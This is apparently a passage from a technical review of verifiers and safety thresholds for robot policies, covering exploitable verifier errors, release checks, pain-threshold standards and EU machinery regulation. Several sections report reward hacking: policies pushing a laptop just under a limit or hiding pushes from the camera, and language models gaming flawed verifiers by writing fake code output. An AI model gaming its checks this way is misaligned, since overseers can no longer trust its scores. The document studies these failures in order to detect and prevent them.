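Once the recordings exist, the team can also test a repair before committing to it. They could add a rule about cups and electronics, then replay every run with the measured facts and again with the recognised ones. If the new rule catches the spill only with the measured facts, the check needs both the rule and a better way to detect whether the cup is full.

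## Whether a fixed verifier stays reliable when a policy is optimised against it

The error rates so far come from runs that nobody produced to fool the verifier, so they are a poor guide once something searches for the verifier's mistakes. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 1% of unsafe plans, independently each time, and a robot's planner has only unsafe plans to offer. If the planner keeps proposing new plans until one passes, the chance that one gets through within 100 attempts is 63%. Training is a more powerful search, because the policy repeats whatever got through. An attacker can also search, by trying many requests or scenes.

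### Four sources of judgement and four uses

Wan and colleagues compare four families of verifier by availability and credibility. A verifier is more available when its verdicts take fewer resources and come earlier and more often. It is more credible when a high score is stronger evidence that the robot did the task. They find that credibility falls as availability rises across the four families.

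| Source of the judgement | Availability | Limit on credibility |
|---|---|---|
| People | Low, because each verdict takes human effort | People can be subjective or inconsistent |
| Written rules | High once the facts are available | The rule, the facts and the physical assumptions must fit the task |
| Trained models | High, with frequent feedback | Accuracy depends on the training data |
| The policy's own internal signals | Highest, at almost no extra cost | The signals describe the model, not the task |

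This ordering is a qualitative judgement rather than a measured law, and fixed rules fit it least well. In a simulator, these rules are easy to apply and use exact facts, so the trade-off appears only on a real robot.

How much credibility a verifier needs depends on what engineers do with the verdict:

| Use | Where the behaviours come from | What the verifier needs | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|---|
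| Selecting training data | A fixed collection | Good average accuracy, with false accepts and false rejects counted separately | Teach the policy a failure |
| Ranking policies | Runs produced without access to the score | Good average accuracy and calibrated scores | Put the wrong policy into service |
| Training reward | A policy that learns from the score | No exploitable mistakes | Teach the policy to satisfy the verifier without doing the task |
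| Runtime check | A live policy, with milliseconds to decide | No exploitable mistakes and little delay | Damage hardware |

Wan and colleagues expect a verifier's errors to average out when it is used for data selection and ranking. When it is used for rewards and runtime checks, one rare kind of behaviour that wrongly scores well can make it unusable, because the search may find that behaviour.

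In practice these uses overlap. Zhang and Shah's verifier, for example, both chooses movements and selects runs for retraining. Choosing among five proposed movements is a mild search, but many rounds of choosing and retraining could move the policy towards whatever the verifier overrates. A runtime check is exposed to little search if nobody trained the policy against it and nobody is attacking it.

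### The laptop at 4.9 cm

Suppose a team rewards a policy for every run that ends with the plates in the sink and the laptop at most 5 cm from where it started, with a slightly larger reward for faster runs. One plate usually stands behind the laptop, and pushing the laptop aside saves time. Longer pushes save more time, but a run that moves the laptop more than 5 cm gets no reward, so training settles on a push of about 4.9 cm. The check measures from the laptop's position at the start of each run. If the robot clears the table after every meal and always pushes the same way, the laptop will have moved 49 cm after ten meals and could have fallen to the floor.

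This failure comes from the rule. Every reading is correct and every run meets the condition as written, so a better camera would not help. The team could instead measure from where the owner last put the laptop, or reward the satisfaction margin so that each extra centimetre lowers the reward.

In other runs, the arm happens to carry a stack of plates between the camera and the laptop. As with the hidden vase, the recogniser's reading doesn't change, so the arm can push the laptop 9 cm and still earn the reward. The error is in the recogniser rather than the rule. Training makes such runs more common, even though the policy doesn't need to represent the camera.

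A policy can't exploit every recognition error. Suppose readings are randomly wrong, with every error from 1 cm too low to 1 cm too high equally likely. A policy that pushes the laptop 4.9 cm would fail 45% of its runs, so it would learn to stay further from the 5 cm limit. But if readings are always 1 cm too low when a plate covers one edge of the laptop, the policy can learn to cover that edge and push the laptop 5.9 cm.

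### Measurements in language models

Research on language models supports this distinction between random and exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in language-model training. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. One analysis they cite predicts a speed proportional to

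J = 1 − false accept rate − false reject rate

as long as J is positive. A verifier that makes each mistake 20% of the time would therefore leave learning at about 60% of full speed.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used deliberately flawed verifiers to train models on arithmetic. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, much as the laptop rule accepts any displacement up to 5 cm. By about step 50 of training, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the model stopped improving because almost every answer earned full reward.

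Other verifiers accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct verifier and 64.3% when the word was "Certainly". When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code with invented output instead of doing the sum, so it reached only 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even if the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

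An older result shows how the damage can grow with the amount of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the imitations. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. When the search consisted of choosing the best of many answers, the score followed

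R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the choice has moved the answers from the original policy's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α / 2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train no separate reward model.

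Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated a verifier's misjudgements from gaps in its criteria. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions while a verifier checked each answer against a written list of criteria. Three stronger models that were not used in training then checked the same answers. With a weak verifier on medical questions, the share of criteria the verifier newly credited but all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%, while with a strong verifier it stayed between 15% and 21%.

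The strong verifier couldn't make up for gaps in the list. Judges that used the list preferred the trained model, while judges that didn't use it preferred the original. The weak verifier's mistakes are like those of a recogniser that misses a hidden push, and the gaps in the list are like a rule that allows a 4.9 cm push at every meal.

Some flaws in a verifier do little harm. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

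### Measurements in robots

Wan and colleagues found no comparable measurement for a learned robot verifier. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, have since supplied part of it. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained its policy on scores from Robometer, a learned model that rates a run from eight camera frames. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's own record of how far the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials per row:

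| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17% | 14% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 27% | 25% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer raised the success rate, so a team watching only that figure would have noticed nothing wrong. Its overall accuracy also looked good, since it scored a successful run above a failed one 85% of the time. But most of the failures were runs in which the robot made little progress, and these are easy to score low. When the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the successful run higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

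Luo and colleagues explain the result with a simple rule: training makes an outcome more common if its average score exceeds that of the runs it competes with. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. In an idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each run by

e^(score / β)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. If β is 0.5 and every run has the average score for its outcome, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to 23%, at the expense of runs that achieved nothing. The rule also made a correct prediction before training on another task, stacking cubes. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the one arrangement that it flagged and disappeared in the other two.

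*Robometer* (2026) had already reported this flaw in a rival model, RoboReward, which often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object during real-robot training. Training reached 55% success with RoboReward and 85% with Robometer. Robometer evidently wasn't free of the flaw either, even though it did better on this one task.

Policies also exploit learned simulators. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid's policy learned to move its hand into a lifting pose, and the simulated box then jumped into its grasp. The team ran this policy on the real robot and used the recordings to correct the simulator. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that such exploits can make a policy appear to improve while its success on the real robot falls.

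All of this evidence concerns learned models that score a task or predict outcomes. No published study seems to have trained a robot policy against fixed safety rules fed by a recogniser, then used independent instruments to measure how often the policy breaks those rules. Peng and colleagues used fixed rules in training, but only to choose demonstrations in a simulator that supplied exact facts. Luo and colleagues tested two tasks, only one on a real arm, and neither had a protected set. So nobody can yet say how quickly false accepts would increase at the table.

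### Keeping the recogniser out of training

A policy can't learn to exploit a camera's errors if the camera never influences its reward. In a simulator, the reward can use exact positions, and the drawer results suggest that this works. On a real arm, a laboratory could base the reward on markers and contact sensors that the finished robot won't have. But a reward based on exact measurements would still accept the 4.9 cm push.

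Forbidding all movement of the laptop may not work either. When Luo and colleagues withheld the reward from any run that moved an object not named in the instruction, training failed on the drawer task, because successful runs also nudged other drawers. A usable rule has to allow some movement, and a policy can learn to move objects as far as the rule allows.

Their own fix was to put the unnamed objects back in their starting positions after each simulated run, re-render the images and have Robometer score the new images. Wrong-drawer runs then stayed at 16% in simulation and 10.8% on the real arm. This method would be wrong for the laptop condition because it erases the displacement the check has to measure.

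### Separate checks for training and release

A team also needs a release check, which decides whether a finished policy may go into service and plays no part in training it. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the first and last versions of a policy twice, once with the training verifier and once with a panel of verifiers it never trained against. The result is the ratio

gain on the panel / gain on the training verifier

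If the pass rate rises from 40% to 90% on the training verifier but only from 40% to 60% on the panel, the ratio of the panel gain to the training verifier gain is 0.4 (20 percentage points divided by 50).

A panel is less independent than its size suggests. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. The release check also becomes less independent with use, because a team that fails it, adjusts the training and tries again is itself optimising against the check. The team should therefore record its attempts and use fresh scenes. The error margin also needs new measurements from the final policy's runs, because training changes the policy and earlier measurements are no longer exchangeable with those from the final version.

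Even an independent panel will pass the 4.9 cm push if every member applies the 5 cm rule, so at least one release check should not use the rule. For example, people who haven't read it could be asked whether they would let the robot clear their own table.

Using several sensors makes it harder for a policy to hide a push. But if the reward uses two cameras, the policy may learn to block both, so it helps to keep one sensor out of the reward and use it only for the release check. Sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and a pressure mat, are less likely to fail together. An attacker would also have to produce several false readings that agree, which makes deliberate deception harder in a way that signed data alone does not.

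### Reviewing high-scoring runs

Human reviewers can find exploits efficiently by starting with the runs that score highest. In one drawer experiment, 17% of almost 21,000 runs were wrong-drawer failures, but these made up 13 of the 16 runs that Robometer scored highest. A random sample of 16 runs would have contained about three such failures.

This works only when exploits score unusually well. If the reward is just pass or fail, a run that pushes the laptop 4.9 cm scores the same as one that never touches it. Reviewers would find such pushes more easily by plotting the laptop's displacement in every run. A cluster just below 5 cm that was absent before training would suggest that the policy has learned to push the laptop about as far as the verifier allows.

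Checking the reward before training can also help. Luo and colleagues label 120 to 512 runs of the initial policy and reject a reward if it scores wrong-object runs above the runs they compete with. The method's predictions were correct in all nine of their experiments, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The method can test only for failures that someone has thought to label and that the initial policy already produces, so it would miss an exploit that the policy first learns during training.

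### A shared test of exploitability

Wan and colleagues note that no shared benchmark yet compares how exploitable verifiers are on a fixed set of candidate behaviours. For the table, such a benchmark could contain recorded runs with pushes just over the limit, pushes hidden behind plates and repeated small pushes, along with true positions measured by instruments. Every verifier would score the same runs, and the organisers would report how many of the runs each verifier scored highest were unsafe.

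A fixed collection would mostly contain tricks that worked on earlier verifiers, so the organisers would also have to train the same initial policy against each verifier, with the same budget, and compare false accept rates before and after training. Detecting a rise in the false accept rate from 1% to 3% with 80% probability would take roughly 770 unsafe runs from each version of the policy. The organisers could also plant a known flaw in a recogniser to see which defences expose it, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with language-model judges.

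The most useful comparison would be between a learned judge and fixed rules fed by a recogniser. If optimising the policy raised false accepts only for the learned judge, that would be strong evidence for fixed rules. If it raised them equally for both, rerunning the fixed rules with exact positions in place of the recogniser's output would show whether the policy was exploiting the recogniser or the rules.

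## Where the threshold numbers come from

Even a fixed verifier with exact positions and no exploitable errors would only apply the limits someone gave it. In the table example, the laptop is allowed to move 5 cm, but the right number depends on which harm the limit should prevent. Suppose the laptop is 24 cm deep and its front edge is 3 cm from the edge of the table. It will fall once its middle passes the table's edge, which takes a push of 15 cm. If the charging cable has 6 cm of slack, a push of more than 6 cm could pull out the plug. An owner who wants nothing disturbed might choose 5 mm, the limit in *SafeVLA-Bench*.

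Thresholds in robot safety checks come from at least five places:

| Origin | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|
| A gap in measured data | A reading must last 5 frames before the check accepts it |
| A tolerance, where the data has no gap | A robot may touch a forbidden object for up to 20 frames |
| The physics of the equipment | An object counts as still below 5 cm per second |
| Studies of human pain and injury | A robot may press on a fingertip only up to a set pressure |
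| A search for failures in simulation | A robot may lift only objects lighter than 0.94 kg |

### Gaps, tolerances and equipment

Huang and colleagues explain how they chose the constants in *SAFEMANIP* and acknowledge that measurements settled only some of them. The best-supported number is the 5-frame window that filters out flickering readings. In recordings of whether an object was stable, noise lasted 1 or 2 frames and real stability lasted at least 7, so any window from 3 to 6 frames would have sorted those readings the same way. The 10-frame window for detecting the gripper's approach to an object has similar support, because real approaches lasted at least ten times as long.

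However, the team measured the gap only for stability. It also uses 5 frames to decide which object the gripper holds, whether food has entered a container and whether the microwave is empty, and it uses the same windows in both simulators without measuring them separately in each.

Contact durations show no such gap. They tail off smoothly, so a touch of 0.95 seconds is much like one of 1.05 seconds. Huang and colleagues set the contact tolerance at 20 frames, or one second, because 90% of the contacts they measured were no longer than that. They call this a policy choice. The 95th percentile would have given a looser rule and the 80th a stricter one. The limit also depends on which robot's contacts are measured. A clumsier robot would probably make longer contacts, and the same 90% would then produce a more lenient limit.

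Another limit gives an object 100 frames to settle after the robot lets go. A longer limit could have passed many of the objects that missed it, since 78% of them settled before the recording ended. The paper justifies not extending the limit by citing the other 22%, which never settled in the recording and would have failed anyway.

The team matched most of the remaining speeds, distances and angles to the scale of the simulated robots, then watched recordings for obvious mistakes, such as a dropped object that the software treated as settled. Some of these numbers apply to only one machine. The gripper counts as closed at 0.0399 in one simulator and 0.02 in the other, because the simulators measure closure differently.

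A threshold that suits the equipment may still allow the hazard. In some of the rules, a container counts as upright if it tilts no more than 15 degrees. That may be fine for an empty cup under a coffee machine, but the nearly full cup described earlier starts to spill at about 14 degrees.

### What the sensitivity test can show

Huang and colleagues varied seven of the benchmark's 27 constants, one at a time, to find out how much the numbers matter. Only the contact tolerance affected agreement with their human reviewer, which was 100% at every setting up to 20 frames and 75% at 40. Changing the other six constants changed none of the 6,680 verdicts they compared.

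The team concludes that 20 frames is at the edge of what the reviewer would accept. Their test gives good reason not to raise the tolerance to 40 frames, but little reason to prefer 20 to 10. The reviewer checked every violation flagged at 20 frames and confirmed them all. Raising the tolerance can only remove flags, so agreement on those cases can only fall. Lowering it can only add flags, and the reviewer had confirmed just 19 passing cases that could reveal a wrong flag. If the team had started from 10 frames and the reviewer had again confirmed every flag, the edge might well have appeared to be at 10.

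The other six results also cover a narrow set of cases. The audited cases come from human operators successfully completing tasks, and most of the violations involved contact. A policy that fumbles its grasps may produce many more readings close to the limits on slipping and settling. Repeating the test on policy runs, with a reviewer who also watches a large sample of passes, would show whether those limits matter where the benchmark uses them.

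### Limits taken from human pain

The collision rule in *SAFEMANIP* measures how long a contact lasts but not its force, so it allows a violent blow that lasts half a second. Industrial standards for contact with people limit force and pressure instead, and some of those limits come from experiments on volunteers.

The best-known experiment took place at the University of Mainz, with funding from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance organisation. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. They measured 29 points on the body, in three rounds. At each point, a machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against the skin with steadily increasing force until the person first felt pain. DGUV gives the results for two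 of the points:

| Point on the body | Measurement | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | Force | 9 N | 15 N | 26 N |
| Chewing muscle | Peak pressure | 34 N/cm² | 66 N/cm² | 182 N/cm² |
| Pad of the index finger | Force | 35 N | 58 N | 102 N |
| Pad of the index finger | Peak pressure | 84 N/cm² | 185 N/cm² | 341 N/cm² |

A force of 58 newtons is about the weight of 6 kg. At both points, the force at the 90th percentile was almost three times the force at the 10th. Most of this variation came from differences between people. Men and metal workers tolerated more force, while age made little difference.

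Such a spread does not determine a single limit. A fingertip limit of 35 newtons would have spared about 90% of the volunteers any pain, and a limit of 58 newtons would have spared about half. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* says only that limits "can be derived from the distributions", and the research project left it to the standards committees to decide how to use the results. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, sets its pressure limits for clamping at the 75th percentile. For the fingertip, that is between 185 and 341 N/cm². A contact at the limit would therefore have reached the pain threshold of about three quarters of the volunteers.

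This shows that limits based on pain thresholds are not necessarily painless for most people. However, the threshold marks only the first feeling of pain, and injuries were rare, with 16 small bruises recorded in 12,047 measurements.

The committee also chose pain as the criterion. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes two options, the onset of pain and the onset of injury, such as swelling or a minor bruise, and bases the choice on the risk of a collision. Pain is easier to test because a volunteer can end the experiment before being injured.

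The Mainz experiment covers only clamping, in which the robot traps a body part and the pressure builds up slowly. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* notes that the specification's limits for impacts came from surveys of existing literature, then describes a trial that tested impacts on people. DGUV (2019) set out to measure limits for both clamping and impacts, using probes of different shapes. Its first hypothesis was that people can tolerate more when the contact is shorter.

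### The 2025 standard and the people it leaves out

According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated the requirements for collaborative robots from the older specification. Part 2 now contains the contact limits. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, explains that the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and the force limits for broad, padded surfaces. A force of 50 newtons spread over 5 cm² produces an average pressure of 10 N/cm². The same force applied through 0.25 cm² at the edge of a tool produces 200 N/cm², which is above the median pain threshold for a fingertip.

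A robot arm can therefore meet the limits with one tool and exceed them with another. This fits the revision's main conceptual change. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), engineers can now design and validate only an application, not a robot by itself, as collaborative. ISO (2025) includes a separate clause on verifying the biomechanical limits.

The right limit also depends on which part of the body the robot might hit. Factories can handle this without a recogniser by restricting where the arm may go, for example by keeping its work area away from the head and neck, as DGUV suggests. At a kitchen table, a child's face may be at the height of an adult's hand, and the median force threshold for the chewing muscle is about a quarter of that for the fingertip. A household robot would need either to recognise the body part or to apply the lowest limit everywhere.

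The Mainz sample included no children and nobody over 66, and DGUV warns that the results do not readily transfer to people who are ill. The ISO standard's scope partly reflects this gap by excluding household products, healthcare and any use in which the public or non-working adults have access. An engineer who copies the fingertip limit into a home robot would be using a number from healthy working-age adults to protect untested groups, such as children and people over 66.

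### Limits found by making a simulated robot fail

Engineers can also vary the working conditions until the robot starts to fail and set the limit there. Kim (2026), who works for the Seoul company AgentAI, did this in *ROBOGATE* with a simulated Franka Panda arm picking up and placing objects. A script controlled the arm, not a learned policy. The first 10,000 runs covered a wide range of weights, sizes, friction levels and other conditions. The next 10,000 concentrated on conditions where the arm had succeeded 30–70% of the time, because the boundary between success and failure runs through them. Kim also tested a UR5e arm with a suction gripper in 10,000 runs.

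For the Franka arm, Kim recommends handling only objects with a friction coefficient above 0.49 and a mass below 0.94 kg. The two limits come from different criteria. The friction limit is the coefficient at which the arm's success rate crosses 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.545. The mass limit is the bottom of a weight band in which both arms succeeded less than 40% of the time. Kim divided the range of weights into ten equal bands, so a different number of bands would have moved the limit. Under the 50% criterion, the mass limit would be 0.42 kg, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.75 kg, which doesn't include 0.94 kg.

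Separate limits also miss combinations. Kim fitted a formula for the probability of success p, given friction μ and mass m in kilograms:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm

An object with a friction of 0.5 and a mass of 0.9 kg is within both limits. The right-hand side is then −0.63, which gives a success rate of 35%. (Kim's text says that a 1 kg object needs a friction of 0.62 to reach 50%, but the published formula gives 0.82.)

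A 50% success rate is also an odd standard for a safety limit. Kim's own release test requires at least 92% success and no collisions. Under the formula, a 100-gram object needs a friction of 0.43 for 50% success but 1.11 for 92%, close to the highest friction in the experiment. The search shows how success changes with friction, but somebody has to choose the required success rate.

Most of the failures in the 20,000 Franka runs weren't dangerous in themselves. Timeouts made up 38% of them and collisions 20%. Above a friction of 0.77, collisions were the most common failure, so a better grip doesn't guarantee a safer robot. The limits therefore indicate where the arm stops being useful more than where it becomes harmful. They also come entirely from simulation, and Kim plans 500 runs on a real arm to check whether the boundary is in the same place.

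### Choosing a confidence level

Conformal calibration replaces a guess about the recogniser's error with a measured margin, but somebody still has to choose how often the margin should hold. In the earlier example with 99 test scenes, the margin at 95% could be 3.1 cm even though the recogniser was off by 40 cm in two scenes. At 99%, the margin would equal the largest error, 40 cm, and no run could pass the 5 cm limit. Both margins come from the same measurements, so the measurements can't be used to decide which percentage is right.

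A percentage is at least easier to discuss than a margin in centimetres. If the robot clears the table three times a day and the check takes one reading each time, a 95% margin will be too small about once a week, and a 99.9% margin about once a year. Most of those misses would be harmless, because the laptop would usually have hardly moved. The owner might accept one miss a week for a laptop but not for a hot pan near a child. The stricter level also requires at least 999 measured scenes, so the choice may depend on the testing budget.

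### The price of a tighter threshold

Suppose a team measures 1,000 runs at the table. The laptop stays still in 700 of them, moves 4 cm in 200 and moves 6 cm in 100. Only the last group is unsafe under the 5 cm limit. The recogniser's reading is exact in 40% of runs, 1 cm too low in 20%, 1 cm too high in 20%, and 2 cm off in each direction in 10%. The team can then choose the highest reading that the check should pass:

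| Highest reading that passes | Unsafe runs passed (false accepts) | Safe runs failed (false rejects) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 70 | 0 |
| 5 cm | 30 | 20 |
| 4 cm | 10 | 60 |
| 3 cm | 0 | 140 |
| 2 cm | 0 | 180 |

For example, a 6 cm push reads as 4 cm in 10 runs and 5 cm in 20, so a 5 cm threshold passes 30 unsafe runs. A 4 cm push reads as 6 cm in 20 runs, and the same threshold fails all of them.

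Each step down the table gives a worse trade-off than the last. Going from 5 cm to 4 cm catches 20 more unsafe runs and fails 40 more safe ones, or two for each unsafe run caught. Going from 4 cm to 3 cm fails eight more safe runs for each additional unsafe one caught. Going down to 2 cm fails another 40 safe runs and catches no more unsafe ones. The choice depends on how many needless failures a team would accept to catch one unsafe run, which can't be determined from the recordings. A team that would accept five should choose 4 cm, and one that would accept ten should choose 3 cm.

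A better recogniser would reduce both kinds of error at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. With exact readings, a 5 cm threshold would classify all 1,000 runs correctly.

A better policy also changes the calculation. Suppose retraining reduces the number of 6 cm pushes from 100 to 10, while the arm still moves the laptop 4 cm in 200 runs. Lowering the threshold from 5 cm to 4 cm now catches only two more unsafe runs but still fails 40 more safe ones, or 20 for each unsafe run caught. The team that would accept ten needless failures per catch should therefore raise its threshold from 3 cm back to 5 cm, even though the recogniser is no more accurate.

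## Who should set and change the thresholds and protected sets

Recordings can't determine how many needless failures are worth accepting to catch one unsafe run, so someone needs the authority to set the limit. The laptop's owner risks losing it if the limit is too loose, while a limit that is too tight can lead to complaints to the manufacturer. A visitor who leaves a phone on the table may also lose it, despite having no say in setting the limit.

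### The manufacturer

EU law gives much of this authority to the manufacturer. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of each machine, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to remove or reduce them.

Section 1.2.1 of the Regulation's Annex III, on control systems, requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. "Operator" includes anyone who installs, adjusts, cleans or moves the machine. If the machine's behaviour evolves, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space.

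The manufacturer is a natural choice because it knows the machine. The 1.21-metre separation distance calculated earlier depends on the robot's reaction and braking times, which a cafe owner can't easily measure. The manufacturer is also legally responsible for the result. Its main weakness is that it profits from limits its own robot can meet. It also never sees the table, so it can't know that the laptop's cable has only 6 cm of slack.

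A manufacturer also has some influence over which rules apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address a similar question under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, and the evidence for that intention includes the instructions and sales material. Even if a company describes a person detector as a way to save time, the detector still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

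Section 1.2.1 probably allows the laptop's owner to set the laptop limit. Annex III defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so loosening that limit would create a hazardous situation only if somebody could get hurt. The separation distance protects people, so an owner couldn't shorten it.

The Regulation may not apply to the home version of the robot, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. It is arguable whether a robot that clears tables is a household appliance, but the exclusion would not cover the same arm in a cafe.

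### Certifiers and legislators

An independent certifier, called a notified body, can check the manufacturer's choices before the product goes on sale. This check is compulsory for products listed in Part A of the Regulation's Annex I. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The notified body may examine a sample of the product, audit the company's quality system or verify each unit.

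For a machine with a built-in system, compulsory certification covers only that system, so it excludes a learned policy that moves the arm but performs no safety function. The two halves of a safety check can also fall under different rules. A self-evolving recogniser belongs in Part A, while a separately sold unit that applies fixed safety rules would probably count as a "logic unit" in Part B. Draft minutes from the European Commission (2026) confirm that manufacturers can certify Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal.

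Certifiers can inspect test data that a company would never publish, but they are paid by the companies they certify. They also mostly check products against criteria that other people have set, so confirming that a robot reliably enforces a 5 cm limit doesn't show that 5 cm is the right limit.

Legislators are the only candidates who answer to everyone the robot might hurt, including visitors, and they can bind every manufacturer at once. But they work slowly and in general terms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment didn't change the Machinery Regulation's January 2027 start date, its section 1.2.1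 or the list in its Annex I. Some learned safety systems may therefore go on sale under the Machinery Regulation up to a year and a half before its AI requirements apply.

Correcting a single limit can also take a long time. In September 2023 the European Commission passed on a German objection to a standard for garden shredders, according to the minutes of the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). By April 2025 it had decided to keep the standard but add a restriction about ejected objects, and the wording still wasn't final.

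### Whether a frozen network is self-evolving

Most neural networks in robots learn before sale and then stay fixed, or "frozen". The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so companies disagree about whether a frozen network belongs in Part A.

Intertek (2025), a company that sells certification, argues that it does because the behaviour came from learning, and a trained network can respond unpredictably to new situations whether or not it is still learning. If regulators agreed, Intertek would gain business and manufacturers would spend more, so both have a financial interest in the answer.

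The narrower reading treats learning and self-evolution as separate properties, as does Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation*. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* gives a continuously updating algorithm as its example, which fits this reading but doesn't show that frozen networks are excluded.

The wording seems to favour the narrow reading. If every trained network were self-evolving, the phrase "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough. Under Annex III, manufacturers must also consider hazards that may arise over the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen network doesn't evolve after sale. The Regulation's purpose supports the broad reading better than its wording does. One reason for putting a product in Part A is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology,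 and freezing a network removes only part of that uncertainty.

How much depends on the answer varies with the way a company sells its recogniser. For a frozen network that detects people, the consequences would probably be as follows:

| How the company sells the network | If frozen networks count as self-evolving | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate safety component | Certifier required | Certifier required unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant |
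| Built into the company's own robot | Certifier required for that system | Company can assess it alone |

The difference in the first row is small until suitable standards exist. At the April 2025 meeting, the European Commission confirmed that manufacturers can't avoid a certifier just because a standard is late. The second row matters more, because a robot maker that trains its own recogniser could put it on the market without any outside check. (The table assumes that the robot isn't in Annex I for some other reason.)

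Freezing the network also doesn't fix the robot's behaviour permanently. A manufacturer could retrain the network every month and send out each frozen version as an update. The robot's behaviour would then change with each update, and the old error margins would no longer apply.

Official guidance hasn't settled the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the first four chapters of the Commission's guide were approved on 5 November 2026. One of them covers parts of section 1.2.1, but not the part about who sets the limits. In October, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The guide won't be legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

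### Standards committees

Numerical limits, such as the pressure limit for a fingertip, usually come from standards rather than laws. Committees of experts draft the standards, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them. Over 120 experts from 17 countries are working on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for robots that must balance to stay upright, and they aim to publish it in 2028. These robots need their own standard partly because the usual emergency response, cutting the power, can make them fall on someone.

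ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers AI in functional safety, the field concerned with whether protective functions work when people need them. "TS" stands for technical specification, which committees can publish with less agreement than a full standard requires, usually while a subject is still developing. The contact limits for collaborative robots also began in a technical specification.

The best argument for committees is that they pool experience no single manufacturer has. They also set the same limit for every manufacturer, so a company can't win customers by quietly choosing a looser one. But a committee's limit can be late, out of date or wrong for a particular room. In April 2025 the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. A study for the Commission had screened about 300 standards and found that most didn't use up-to-date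 body measurements. Germany wanted tighter rules on hands touching moving parts in household appliances, but the Commission put off a decision, partly because it lacked current data on hands and fingers.

Firms that sell safety systems help lead such work, and industry is also prominent in the groups that advise on the law. At the same meeting, a trade association's representative spoke as chair of a European standards committee. A speaker from Pilz, which makes safety equipment, gave a presentation on cyber-safety and recommended a standard for protective sensors. A status report from the European Commission (2026) lists trade associations as leading two of the subgroups drafting the guide.

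There is a good case for involving these firms, because they know how sensors fail and can pay engineers to spend years on a draft. Pilz's presentation drew on its own experience of a serious cyber-attack, which few academics could have offered. But a supplier can push for a requirement that its own product meets and a cheaper rival's doesn't. Robot makers, by contrast, want limits that let their machines work faster, so the two groups partly check each other. Neither group has much reason to represent people who may stand near a robot but will never buy one.

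Union and consumer groups also attended the April 2025 meeting, but they can't judge a threshold from the number alone. Committees could publish the data behind each threshold, the alternatives they rejected and the employers of the people who proposed it. Outsiders could then see, for instance, that a fingertip limit is based on tests with healthy adults.

### Employers and households

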